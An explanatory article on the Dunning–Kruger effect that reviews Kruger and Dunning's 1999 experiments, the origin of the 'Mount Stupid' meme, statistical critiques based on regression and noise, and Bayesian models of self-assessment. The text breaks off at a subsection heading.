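# The Dunning–Kruger effect: the experiments, the statistical critiques and its use in arguments about modesty

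## The 1999 experiments and the "Mount Stupid" curve

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how well they did, and by much more than good performers misjudge themselves. It is named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who published four experiments on it in 1999, when Dunning taught at Cornell University and Kruger was a graduate student there. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning recalled that the name came from someone on the internet who started writing about a "Dunning-Kruger syndrome" years later and then put up a Wikipedia page.

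People now use the name for several different things. The Dunning–Kruger pattern is the overestimate itself, whatever causes it. The dual-burden account is Kruger and Dunning's explanation that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice the lack. Psychologists still dispute this explanation. Many people who hear the name picture a curve with a peak called "Mount Stupid" near its left edge. That curve comes from a webcomic, and the experiments contain nothing like it.

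### How the experiments measure self-knowledge

Most of the numbers in this literature are percentiles. A student at the 12th percentile has done better than about 12 percent of the group. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), students rated themselves on a percentile scale from 0 (the very bottom) to 99 (the very top), with 50 as exactly average.

Kruger and Dunning then sorted everyone by score into four equal groups and compared each group's average score with its average self-estimate. The resulting graph, called the quartile plot, has been the standard picture of the effect ever since. The line for actual scores always climbs steeply because the groups are sorted by score, and the bottom quarter of any set of people will average somewhere near the 12th percentile. Only the line for self-estimates is informative.

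A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a higher score goes with neither a higher nor a lower self-estimate. If people knew exactly where they stood, the correlation between score and self-estimate would be 1, but the measured correlation is always well below that.

Psychologists already knew that people tend to overestimate themselves. Most people rate themselves above the average of their group, a pattern called the better-than-average effect. Kruger and Dunning cite earlier surveys in which high school students rated themselves above their peers in leadership, business managers rated themselves as more able than the typical manager, and football players said they had more "football sense" than their teammates. They wanted to know whether some people overestimate themselves more than others, and why.

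### The dual-burden account

Their answer is based on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, such as telling which of one's answers are right. Writing a correct sentence requires knowing the rules of grammar, and so does spotting a mistake. Someone who doesn't know the rules therefore has two burdens, making errors and failing to notice them.

The account also has to explain why people who cannot see their mistakes become overconfident. People usually pick the answer that seems best to them, so they assume it is right unless they see a sign that it is wrong. Without this tendency, the account would predict only that poor performers are unsure how they did, and they might as easily guess too low as too high.

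Kruger and Dunning use the word "incompetent" throughout, which has misled some readers. In a footnote, they define it as being less competent than one's peers in a specific domain, and they draw no sharp line between competent and incompetent people. All their subjects were Cornell undergraduates, so the "incompetent" were university students who scored in the bottom quarter.

They drew four predictions from the account:

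- Poor performers will overestimate themselves far more than good performers do.
- Poor performers will be worse at recognizing competence when they see it, in their own work or in anyone else's.
- Seeing other people's work will therefore not help them correct their view of themselves.
- Making them more competent will help, since it supplies what they need to see their earlier mistakes.

### Four tests at Cornell

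In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of a panel of professional comedians. Eight comedians had replied to the researchers' emails, but Kruger and Dunning dropped the ratings of one who disagreed with all the others. The students then estimated their own ability to recognize what's funny, on average placing themselves at the 66th percentile. The bottom quartile, whose scores put them at the 12th percentile, placed themselves at the 58th.

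Humor is hard to grade, as Kruger and Dunning admit, because a student who disagrees with seven comedians may just have different taste. Their next three studies therefore used tests with right answers: 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test, 20 grammar questions from a guide for a teachers' examination, and ten problems of a type called the Wason selection task. In these studies the students also estimated how many questions they had got right. This matters because students can guess the wrong percentile by misjudging other people as well as by misjudging themselves.

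| Test | Students | Bottom quartile: actual percentile | Bottom quartile: own estimate | Bottom quartile: right answers, actual and guessed | Top quartile: actual percentile | Top quartile: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 and 14.2 of 20 | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 and 12.9 of 20 | 89th | 70th |
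| Card task | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 and 5.5 of 10 | 90th | 79th |

Across the four studies, participants in the bottom quartile overestimated their standing by an average of 50 percentile points, while those in the other three quartiles overestimated theirs by an average of just over 6.

In the logic study, the 45 students guessed on average that they had 13.3 answers right, very close to the true average of 12.9. But the bottom quartile guessed 14.2 and the top quartile 14.0. Students at both ends gave practically the same number, and the bottom group was far off mainly because its real score was so much lower. The correlations between score and the three self-estimates in that study ran from .05 to .19, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the grammar study, the correlation between the guessed and actual number of right answers was .54, so weaker students there did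 have some idea that they had done worse, though they greatly underestimated how much worse.

The card task produced the most lopsided result, with the bottom quartile averaging 0.3 correct answers out of ten and everyone in the top quartile getting a perfect score. Each problem shows four cards, say A, 7, B and 4, and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there must be an odd number on the other". The student must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. The 7 is a tempting choice, but nothing on its other side could break the rule. A student with the wrong method can apply it to all ten problems with no sense of difficulty and get them all wrong.

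### Grading other people's answers

The pattern alone does not establish its cause, so Kruger and Dunning ran two further tests to investigate the mechanism. In the first, they invited back 17 students from the bottom quartile of the grammar study and 19 from the top quartile, four to six weeks after the original test. Each student graded five other participants' tests, knowing that the five had the same average and spread of scores as the whole group.

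The bottom scorers graded less accurately. Their grades correlated with the true scores at an average of .37, compared with .66 for the top scorers. The students then reviewed their own tests and re-rated themselves. Top scorers raised their percentile estimates, which had been too low. Bottom scorers' estimates also rose, though not significantly, even though they had just seen better work than their own.

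This fits the second and third predictions. However, the samples are small and each student's correlation is based on only five tests, so the order of the two numbers is more reliable than their sizes. People who know less grammar can be expected to be worse at marking it, so the more informative result is that the marking exercise did not change their view of themselves.

### Ten minutes of logic training

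Kruger and Dunning called the second test the best "acid test" of their proposal. After the card task, half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to solve such problems, while the other half spent that time on an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own earlier answers as right or wrong and estimated their performance again.

The 19 trained students in the bottom quartile lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0. They also lowered their estimated percentile on the test from the 51st to the 32nd, which was still too high. The 18 untrained students in that quartile raised their score estimate slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3, after looking at their own work again without learning anything new.

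The result is striking, but the training packet taught people how to mark the test they had just taken. Handing the papers back already marked would presumably have produced a similar drop in their estimates. The experiment does count against the explanation that weak students were protecting their self-esteem and would have kept a flattering estimate whatever they learned, because they gave up most of the overestimate within minutes. It also supports a narrow version of the dual-burden account, in which not knowing a rule is enough to stop people seeing that their answers break it. It gives much less support to the idea that poor performers also have a separate weakness in metacognition.

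The measure of metacognition in this study has a related problem. Kruger and Dunning counted how many of the ten answers each student correctly identified as right or wrong. In the bottom quartile, untrained students averaged 3.5 and trained students 9.3. But for a student with every answer wrong, that count equals ten minus the number of answers the student believes are right. The untrained group believed it had 6.3 right, which would give 3.7, and the trained group believed it had 1.0 right, which would give 9.0. For these students, "poor metacognition" and "overestimated the score" are nearly the same measurement. This overlap also affects Kruger and Dunning's statistical analysis, in which metacognitive skill appeared to explain the link between training and better self-estimates.

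Kruger and Dunning might reply that the overlap is the point. On their account, in a field like logic, knowing how to do the task and knowing how to judge it are the same knowledge, and Dunning still described the two as "practically the same thing" in the Nautilus interview. But this makes the account close to true by definition in such fields, and it leaves open how much of the 50-point overestimate the account explains. They already discuss one competing explanation, regression toward the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. Later researchers have built better tests of metacognition than this one.

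### Why the best students guessed too low

The top quartile made the opposite mistake, ranking themselves too low in all four studies, by 18 percentile points in the logic study. Kruger and Dunning attribute this to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think and answer as one does. A student who finds the grammar test easy assumes that everyone else did too, and so reports a middling rank for an excellent performance.

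If that is right, top students should misjudge their rank but estimate their own score accurately. In the grammar study, they guessed that they had 16.9 right answers and actually had 16.4. After seeing how badly some of their classmates had done, they raised their percentile estimates but did not change their score estimates, which also fits the explanation. The logic study fits less well because top students also underestimated their own score, guessing 14.0 when they had 16.9. Wrong beliefs about classmates cannot explain that underestimate, which fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

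Dunning does not count the modesty of top performers as part of the effect. When Nautilus asked him about it, he attributed it to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in remembering what others don't know. Psychologists had studied this difficulty for years before 1999.

### Where Kruger and Dunning expected no effect

Kruger and Dunning expected the dual burden only in fields where knowledge of the subject is most of the skill, which is a narrower claim than the paper's reputation suggests. In sport, people can know what to do without being able to do it, and the result is easy to see. A bad golfer may understand club selection perfectly well and still hit the ball into a parked car. Kruger and Dunning doubted that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball.

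Kruger and Dunning also argued that people can overestimate themselves only if they know enough about a subject to produce an answer that feels plausible. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. On such tasks, if they show any bias, they tend to rate themselves as worse than their peers.

Kruger and Dunning thought inflated self-ratings probably had other causes too, including wishful thinking and selective memory. They wrote that their account could not explain the slight overestimation among everyone above the bottom quartile. They were also puzzled that university students could reach adulthood without learning that their grammar was weak. They suggested that people seldom tell each other such things, and that failure is easy to blame on other causes, such as bad luck or a lack of effort.

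### The curve that nobody measured

The popular graph differs from the charts in the 1999 article. It plots confidence against knowledge or experience. Confidence rises sharply as soon as a beginner learns anything, peaks, collapses, and then climbs slowly again as expertise develops. In *Fake Graph* (2020), an English teacher describes sketching this curve on the whiteboard in nearly every course for years to cheer up discouraged students. While looking for a cleaner copy, the teacher noticed that one version said "No nothing" instead of "Know nothing", began to wonder what the axes measured, and looked up the 1999 article. Each of the article's charts had only four points, one for each quartile.

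Kruger and Dunning compared different people on a single test, so their data cannot show whether anyone's confidence rises or falls over a course of study. The self-estimates also lack the early peak of the "Mount Stupid" curve. Between the bottom and top quartiles, they go from the 53rd percentile to the 79th in the card task, from the 61st to the 70th in grammar, and from the 62nd to the 68th in logic. The closest to an exception is in the logic study, where the guessed number of right answers was nearly the same in the bottom quartile (14.2) as in the top (14.0).

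This also refutes the most common misreading, that stupid people think they are smarter than experts. Poor performers think they are much better than they are, but they typically still don't think they are as good as the people who really are good, as Yarkoni (2010) explained in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*. In the card task, the bottom quartile's estimates were not significantly above the 50th percentile, so those students thought they were about average. Yet the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme's *Dunning-Kruger Effect* states that the lowest scorers in the study were also the most confident. Yarkoni suspected that the wrong version appeals to a wish for justice, since it is pleasant to believe that people who boast must be bad at what they boast about. "Stupid" is also the wrong word, because the studies measured particular skills and not general intelligence.

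The name "Mount Stupid" seems to come from a joke in the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*. The strip (Weinersmith, 2020) plots "willingness to opine on a topic" against knowledge of it, labels the summit Mount Stupid, and lists things people say from the top. It mentions neither Dunning nor Kruger, and willingness to opine is not the same as confidence in one's own ability. The 2020 date is for a rerun; a blog post from January 2012, *economics of attention* (2012), already refers to the comic's Mt. Stupid.

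In September 2014, according to Know Your Meme, Joseph Paris published "Lessons from Mt. Stupid", which presented the climb as the Dunning–Kruger effect and added a "Valley of Despair", a "Slope of Enlightenment" and a "Plateau of Sustainability". His graph plotted confidence against wisdom. It is hard to establish whether anyone had combined the joke with the effect earlier, but many versions followed, and at least one that the English teacher found carried the title of the 1999 article as if it were the source. *Dunning–Kruger Effect 01.svg*, a copy that 忍者猫 (2020) uploaded to Wikimedia Commons, now has the warning "No scientific base". The phrase "Mount Stupid" has nonetheless reached official safety material, such as the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Flying near Mount Stupid*.

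### What happens to real beginners

Dunning later studied how confidence changes as people learn, and the results are the closest in the research to the popular curve. Sanchez and Dunning (2018) reported six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners*. In four of them, participants learned a task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms, through repeated examples. The symptoms were only probabilistic clues, so participants had to work out over many cases which ones to rely on.

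The participants were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to hasty theorizing, in which people built elaborate, mistaken ideas about the task from a handful of experiences. Later cases challenged those ideas, and confidence leveled off for a while.

In the other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same shape outside the laboratory, in people's ratings of their own financial literacy. They report that these ratings surged among young adults, stayed level among older respondents, and began to rise again in late adulthood. Actual financial knowledge rose slowly and steadily through adult life.

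The meme is partly right, since a little learning can produce a burst of overconfidence. But the burst follows a humble start, which agrees with the 1999 remark about Slovenian proverbs, and confidence then levels off, with no Valley of Despair. Kruger and Dunning sorted people by their score on one test, while the zombie studies followed learners from case to case, and a person can be a beginner without being in the bottom quartile. The proposed causes of the overconfidence also differ. In the dual-burden account, poor performers lack the knowledge to see their errors, whereas Sanchez and Dunning's beginners have acquired some wrong knowledge and trust it too much.

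## Simulations and reanalyses: how much of the pattern is statistical

In 1886, Francis Galton found that tall parents had children who were, on average, shorter than they were, while short parents had taller children (recounted in Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022, *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*). This was an early example of regression toward the mean, which usually appears when two measures are imperfectly correlated.

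Test scores and self-estimates are imperfectly correlated, so a quartile plot of them will usually show some regression to the mean. Since 2002, psychologists have argued over how much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern this regression produces, and whether anything is left for the dual-burden account to explain.

### A worked example

Suppose a large group of people take an IQ test. Their scores average 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. They also guess their own IQ, and the guesses average 115 with the same spread. The correlation between score and guess is .3. If both follow a bell curve, people with a given IQ will on average guess

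115 + 0.3 × (IQ − 100)

The bottom quartile averages about 81 on the test and guesses about 109, 28 points too high. The top quartile averages about 119 and guesses about 121, 2 points too high. General optimism adds 15 points to the guesses in both groups, while regression adds another 13 at the bottom and subtracts 13 at the top. A quartile plot of these people would look much like the ones from Cornell, yet nobody in the example is worse than anyone else at judging themselves, because the same formula holds for everyone, with the same scatter around it.

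Kruger and Dunning considered regression in 1999 and doubted that it was the main cause of the pattern. If it were, they argued, the top and bottom quartiles should err by similar amounts in opposite directions, but their bottom quartile erred far more. Regression alone would produce that symmetry, but a uniform upward bias removes it. Psychologists call the combination noise plus bias. The noise is whatever stops self-estimates from tracking scores, and the bias is usually the better-than-average effect.

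The pattern also depends on which measure we use to sort people. Suppose we group the same imaginary people by their guesses. The most modest quartile guesses 96 and actually averages 94, while the most confident quartile guesses 134 and averages 106. Now the most confident people are the ones who are 28 points out. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommended plotting predictions this way in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*.

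### The first critics and the replies

In 2002, Krueger and Mueller attributed the pattern to regression plus a better-than-average effect. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes their paper and points out that it made two separate arguments. The first was the arithmetic above, and the second was that any test measures ability imperfectly, so the worst performers "are not as deficient as they seem". Krueger and Mueller reported that correcting for this unreliability reduced or removed the asymmetry between top and bottom scorers. Kruger and Dunning replied the same year, agreeing that unreliable tests could contribute to the errors but saying that unreliability could not fully explain them. They left the first argument largely unanswered.

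Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) used task difficulty to test the two explanations against each other. People tend to place themselves lower relative to others on hard tasks, so the general bias can shrink or turn negative. The table shows how this would change the IQ example if everything else stayed the same.

| Average guess of the whole group | Bottom quartile (real average 81) | Top quartile (real average 119) |
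|---|---|---|
| 115 | guesses 109, 28 too high | guesses 121, 2 too high |
| 100 | guesses 94, 13 too high | guesses 106, 13 too low |
| 85 | guesses 79, 2 too low | guesses 91, 28 too low |

Burson and colleagues found that top scorers misjudged their rank on hard tasks as badly as bottom scorers did. This weakens the case for treating the accuracy of the best Cornell students as a sign of insight. Those students may have looked accurate because students in general place themselves high, and the best students do rank high. But a rank depends on how other people perform, so Kruger and Dunning could reply that skilled people misjudge their rivals on hard tasks while still knowing their own score.

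Krajc and Ortmann (2008) questioned the sample because Cornell selects its students, so their abilities need not follow a bell curve. They assumed a lopsided distribution instead, with many students bunched near the bottom. They proposed that weaker students there had more trouble working out their standing from the feedback they got, which would be a problem with the information rather than with their metacognition. Schlösser and colleagues tested this in three studies in 2013. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) report in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that the model accounted well for underestimation among high performers but not for overestimation among poor ones.

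Dunning and Kruger's fullest defense came in 2008, in a paper with Ehrlinger, Johnson and Banner. They found the pattern outside the laboratory, in groups such as debate teams and gun owners, and it persisted when they offered cash for accurate estimates. In a college class, correcting for the unreliability of the exam barely changed how much the bottom students overestimated themselves. They also found that poor performers misjudged their own scores as well as other people's.

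These results make it hard to dismiss the pattern as idle boasting or a quirk of Cornell psychology students. But they aren't evidence against the explanation that noise and bias produce the pattern, since that explanation predicts the same result at a debating tournament as in a laboratory.

### Noisy tests and poor self-knowledge

Much of this argument repeated itself because people on both sides confused two sources of regression, noisy tests and poor self-knowledge. A noisy test creates a false pattern because some people land in the bottom quartile through bad luck with the questions, and they will seem to overestimate their ability even if they know it perfectly. If the test is accurate and people misjudge their ability, the pattern is real.

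*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains that the usual method makes the false pattern worse by using the same score twice, first to sort people into groups and then to calculate how far off their self-estimates are. An unlucky score puts someone in the bottom group and makes their self-estimate look further off. The best remedy is to sort people on one set of questions and measure their errors on another. When researchers take steps like this, the pattern shrinks but doesn't go away.

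Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, explored both sources with simulations and a study. They gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked each person to estimate how many out of 100 people of the same age and gender they would beat on an accurate IQ test. On average, people in the bottom quartile placed themselves at the 63rd percentile and those in the top quartile at the 70th.

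Their first simulation had a perfect test and people whose guesses equaled their true skill plus random error. No Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, even when the errors had twice the spread of the skill itself. This contradicts the claim on Replication Index that the pattern is a statistical necessity whenever people are unsure how they did. With errors that large, the correlation between guesses and skill works out to only about .45, but the high and low guesses within each group cancel out. A perfect test produces the pattern only if guesses cluster toward the middle, as they do in the IQ example.

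Greenberg and Cobeta then made the test noisy and kept everyone's self-knowledge perfect, which produced what they call a "fake" effect. Next they restored the perfect test and pulled each person's self-estimate toward the average. This also produced the pattern, and they count it as "real" because people in the simulation do misjudge themselves. Such misjudgment need not be irrational, since someone with little evidence about their ability does well to guess near the average. When they added 6 points to everyone's self-estimate, the simulated line nearly matched the line from their 1,817 participants.

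They say they can't tell how much of their own result is a statistical artifact. A rough calculation suggests that the artifact is the smaller part. They estimate that their test correlates at .75 with general intelligence. People who average 81 on the test would then average about 86 in underlying intelligence, so even those who judged themselves perfectly would seem to overestimate by 5 points. The group's actual self-estimate, the 63rd percentile, corresponds to an IQ of about 105, which is about 24 points above their test score.

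### Random numbers and real students

Other critics used simulated data. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002) generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of .19, the highest Kruger and Dunning had found in their logic study. They treated one number in each pair as knowledge and the other as self-rated knowledge. The bottom quartile averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-rating.

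Nuhfer and colleagues used random numbers to show how noise shapes the standard graphs in two papers in *Numeracy* in 2016 and 2017. If people's self-estimates are random percentiles, they will average about 50 in every quartile. People in the bottom quartile, whose actual scores average near the 12th percentile, will then overestimate themselves by about 38 points on average.

Simulations with random self-estimates establish that a quartile plot can't show whether weak performers are worse judges of themselves than strong ones. McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* goes too far in taking them as a sign that the effect may be a mirage. Random self-estimates describe people who have no idea where they stand, and if real people were like that, the weakest really would be badly wrong about themselves. The simulations also need an added bias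 to match the Cornell results, because purely random guesses are as far off for the strongest performers as for the weakest.

Nuhfer's team also studied real students, who assessed themselves in detail on a science-literacy test. Nuhfer told the McGill Office for Science and Society that only about 5 to 6 percent of people in the data were unskilled and unaware of it. Gaze, a mathematician on the team, reported in 2023 that nearly 80 percent of the unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their ability. Dunning objects that the team sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident, which discarded much of the detail it had collected.

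Nuhfer added that experts and novices overestimate and underestimate themselves equally often, but experts do so "over a narrower range". Kruger and Dunning would also expect experts to judge themselves better, so the narrower range is an odd objection to their account. It might also arise simply because a student near the top of a test has little room to guess too high.

### Floor and ceiling effects

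Magnus and Peresetsky explain the pattern by the limits of the scoring scale. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 can overestimate by at most 5 points but can underestimate by many more. The reverse is true for a student who usually scores near zero. If guesses are even slightly imprecise, the average guess will be too low among the top students and too high among the bottom ones.

Magnus and Peresetsky tested a statistical explanation of the pattern on 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point for coming within 3 points of it. The students were not optimistic overall, since their predictions averaged 38.6 and their grades 39.8. Magnus and Peresetsky modeled each prediction as the true grade plus random error, with limits at both ends, and reported a near-perfect fit without any psychological assumptions.

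The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because they had to set the random error at about 30 points to get it, while the real gaps between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of only 13. With a realistic error of about 13 points, their curve stayed close to the data for weak students but not for strong ones. Floors and ceilings distort these studies, particularly when a test is so hard or so easy that many people get the lowest or highest possible score, but they probably aren't the whole explanation here.

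### Looking for a bend in the line

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) proposed replacing quartile comparisons with tests for patterns that noise plus bias would not produce. If people with less ability are worse at judging themselves, their self-estimates should be more scattered. Self-estimates should also rise less with ability near the bottom than near the top, so a graph of self-estimate against ability would start out nearly flat and get steeper. Noise plus bias alone would produce a straight line with even scatter, as in the IQ example.

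They checked the scatter with the Glejser test, which fits a straight line, measures how far each person falls from it in either direction, and correlates those distances with ability. A clearly negative correlation would mean that less able people's guesses were more scattered. They checked for a bend with quadratic regression, which adds the square of ability to the equation and tests whether the curve fits better than the line. In a sample of 929 people, the Glejser correlation was −.05, close to zero, and the relation was straight. They concluded that the effect is mostly a statistical artifact.

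Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, thought the even scatter came from the way Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted people's answers. Participants had placed themselves in one of 25 boxes, which the two researchers turned into IQ scores in equal steps of 5, from 40 to 160. Box 23 became an IQ of 150, which fewer than one person in a thousand reaches. Hiller suggests that someone who ticks box 23 probably means they're in about the top tenth, an IQ of 119. If that person's real IQ is 115.5, the original coding records an error of 34.5 points instead of 3.5. At the low end, the original coding makes errors smaller. Someone with an IQ of 84.5 who ticks box 10 has an error of half a point under that coding and 11.5 points under Hiller's.

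Hiller admits that this assumes people treated the boxes as percentiles. The forum post *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger* notes that the boxes also had labels, from "very low" to "very high", each covering five boxes. The original coding seems sensible for the "average" boxes, which it gives IQs of 90 to 110, a range that covers half the population, but not for the "very high" boxes, which it starts at 140. Gignac and Zajenkowski replied in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) that they had rerun the analysis with Hiller's coding and still found no evidence for the effect. Gignac had meanwhile come to question whether the Glejser test was valid for this purpose, so the case against the effect now rests mainly on the shape of the line.

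Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, measured how far a flexible curve departs from a straight line in two samples of about 3,500 people each, who had taken tests of grammar and logical reasoning. Overestimation exceeded what the straight line predicts by at most 7 to 9 percentile points, and only among about 0.2 percent of participants, all of whom had scored no better than chance. But people who fall on the line can still be very overconfident, as the bottom quartile is in the IQ example.

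### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Adamecz and colleagues found that self-assessment rises more steeply with ability among people of higher ability. They used records of 4,429 Britons born in a single week in 1970 and combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability, which should be much less noisy than a single test. Their equation implies that, for people one standard deviation below average ability, self-assessment rises by about 0.3 standard deviations per standard deviation of ability. For people one standard deviation above average, it rises by about 0.8. This difference remained when they dropped the top and bottom tenths of the sample, where tests measure least well.

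With the curve included, their model explained 27.6 percent of the variation in self-assessment, up from 25.0 percent. In an American sample, Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) had found a smaller improvement, of about 1 percent. Both teams had to build their measures of self-assessment from coarse answers. The British children were asked, for example, whether "I am clever" applied to them very much, somewhat or not at all. Nobody knows whether the steps between such answers are equal, and unequal steps can make a straight relationship look curved. Hiller raised this objection to a study that found no effect, but it applies to these studies too.

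The wording of the question may also matter. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes work in which Hall and Smith asked students how much they knew about politics in general. The students consistently recognized their lack of expertise. Hall and Smith suggest that asking people about a test they have just taken triggers the better-than-average effect, while a broad question makes them humbler. If so, the size of the pattern depends partly on a bias that researchers can strengthen or weaken by rewording the question.

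Dawson and de Meza (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence evolved as a believable signal of real ability, because the mistakes it causes do less harm to able people. To test this, they reanalyzed data from thousands of participants using a model that allows for luck in test scores and error in people's predictions. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, the more able participants were the most overconfident.

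That requires self-estimates to rise by more than one point for every point of real ability. In the raw data they rise by much less, so the result depends heavily on how much of each score is attributed to luck in the model. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2008 finding that correcting for an unreliable exam changed almost nothing.

### The 2022 exchange in *The Psychologist*

In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) made the statistical case in the British Psychological Society's magazine. Dunning (2022) replied a month later in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*. To answer the criticism that the same score is used twice, he cited Feld and colleagues (2017), who sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then compared their estimates with their results on a new exam. They still found the pattern, though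 it was somewhat weaker.

Dunning also offered evidence that doesn't rely on quartiles. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test. Only three of them realized it before seeing a video of their performance, and 17 did afterward. But a student who failed can be wrong only by thinking they passed. If nearly everyone in the class assumed they had passed, just as few of the failing students would have realized they failed, so the result doesn't show that the weaker students were worse judges of their own performance.

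A study of financial questions supports Dunning more. Asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5 percent compound interest, some people apply a straight-line rule and confidently answer £200, when the answer is £265. People with no such rule are more aware that they don't know. A uniform bias doesn't explain why confidence depends on the kind of mistake a person makes.

Dunning's last point was that people misjudge themselves whatever the cause. In a 2011 review he had complained that calling the pattern regression relabels it without explaining why self-estimates track performance so poorly. The complaint is fair, since the noise-plus-bias account takes the low correlation as given. But explaining that correlation is different from explaining why poor performers in particular lack insight, which is what Kruger and Dunning set out to do in 1999. The low correlation describes the whole group,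 including the top performers.

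## Models of self-assessment, and tests on AI users and language models

A quartile plot records one guess per person, so it can't show how people arrive at their guesses. To find out, some psychologists have modelled mathematically how a person judges their own answers, and others have asked people how sure they are after every question. Both groups find that weaker performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but they disagree about whether this makes those people overestimate their scores.

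### What misjudged answers can explain

Suppose a student gets k of 20 questions right and misjudges each answer with probability e, taking a right answer for wrong or a wrong one for right. On average, the student will count

k(1 − e) + (20 − k)e

answers as right. The first part is the right answers the student recognizes, and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. If e is zero, the count is exact. If e is one half, the student might as well toss a coin for each answer, and everyone counts 10.

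The bottom quartile of the 1999 logic study averaged 9.6 right answers, so the formula predicts a guess of 9.6 + 0.8e, where e is the misjudgment rate. This exceeds 10 only if people misjudge more than half their answers, yet the group guessed 14.2. Misjudging right and wrong answers at the same rate therefore explains at most 0.4 points of the 4.6-point overestimate. The formula can account for the top quartile's guess of 14.0, which was below its actual average of 16.9. A misjudgment rate of 21 percent would produce that guess, because students with few wrong answers mostly err by doubting right ones.

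The missing points among the lowest scorers could come from misjudgments that favor oneself. A student who never doubts a right answer and accepts 44 percent of the wrong ones would count 14.2 answers as right. Kruger and Dunning made a similar assumption, that people trust an answer unless they see a sign that it is wrong. The points could also come from an optimistic prior, meaning that the student had a high opinion of their ability before seeing the test.

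### A model with a prior

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths model a test-taker who starts with a prior belief about their score and updates it by Bayes' rule, using error-prone judgments of each answer. Someone who expected 14 right answers and counts 10 will settle on a number in between, closer to 10 the more reliable the count is. If students misjudge 40 percent of their answers, a student with k right answers will count 8 + 0.2k on average, which is 8 for a student with nothing right and only 12 for one with everything right. A student who knew their judgments were this unreliable would give the count little weight and stay close to the prior.

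In the model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. Jansen and colleagues add allowances for misjudgments and for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The person starts with a bell-shaped prior for their own ability, updates it on what they believe about each answer, and converts the result into an expected score. A more optimistic prior raises everyone's estimates, while more misjudgment flattens the line from weak to strong performers. Together they produce a Dunning–Kruger pattern even if everyone misjudges answers equally often.

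In the simulations, weak performers overestimate themselves even when they know exactly which of their answers are right. This happens because the simulated test-takers report the score they would expect on questions of average difficulty instead of counting their correct answers.

Jansen and colleagues then fitted two versions of the model to new data. In one, everyone has the same misjudgment rate. In the other, which represents the dual-burden account, the rate falls in a straight line as the score rises. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them the closest versions of the Cornell questions that Kruger and Dunning could supply.

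| Test | People | Average score (of 20) | Average guess | Misjudgment rate, same for everyone | Misjudgment rate, depending on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3,515 | 10.17 | 12.49 | 40% | 45% with none right, 35% with all right |
| Logic | 3,543 | 9.45 | 10.86 | 45% | 50% with none right, 35% with all right |

The version with skill-dependent misjudgment fitted better on both tests, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Jansen and colleagues conclude that low performers are less able to tell whether they are right. The two versions look almost the same on a quartile plot, so the researchers needed such large samples to distinguish them.

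However, the improvement reduces the squared error of the predictions by only about 1 percent in grammar and 1.6 percent in logic, and both versions leave more than 90 percent of the variation in people's guesses unexplained. With 3,500 people, even a slight bend in the line is statistically detectable. Gignac's 2024 analysis of samples that match these in size and subject found that the bend mattered for only about 0.2 percent of participants.

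It is also unclear what the misjudgment rate measures. Jansen and colleagues inferred it from people's guesses of their total score and did not ask about individual answers. They found that changing how firmly people hold their prior affects the curve in much the same way as changing the misjudgment rate. A flat line could therefore come from firm beliefs about one's ability instead of poor judgment of one's answers.

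### Asking about every answer

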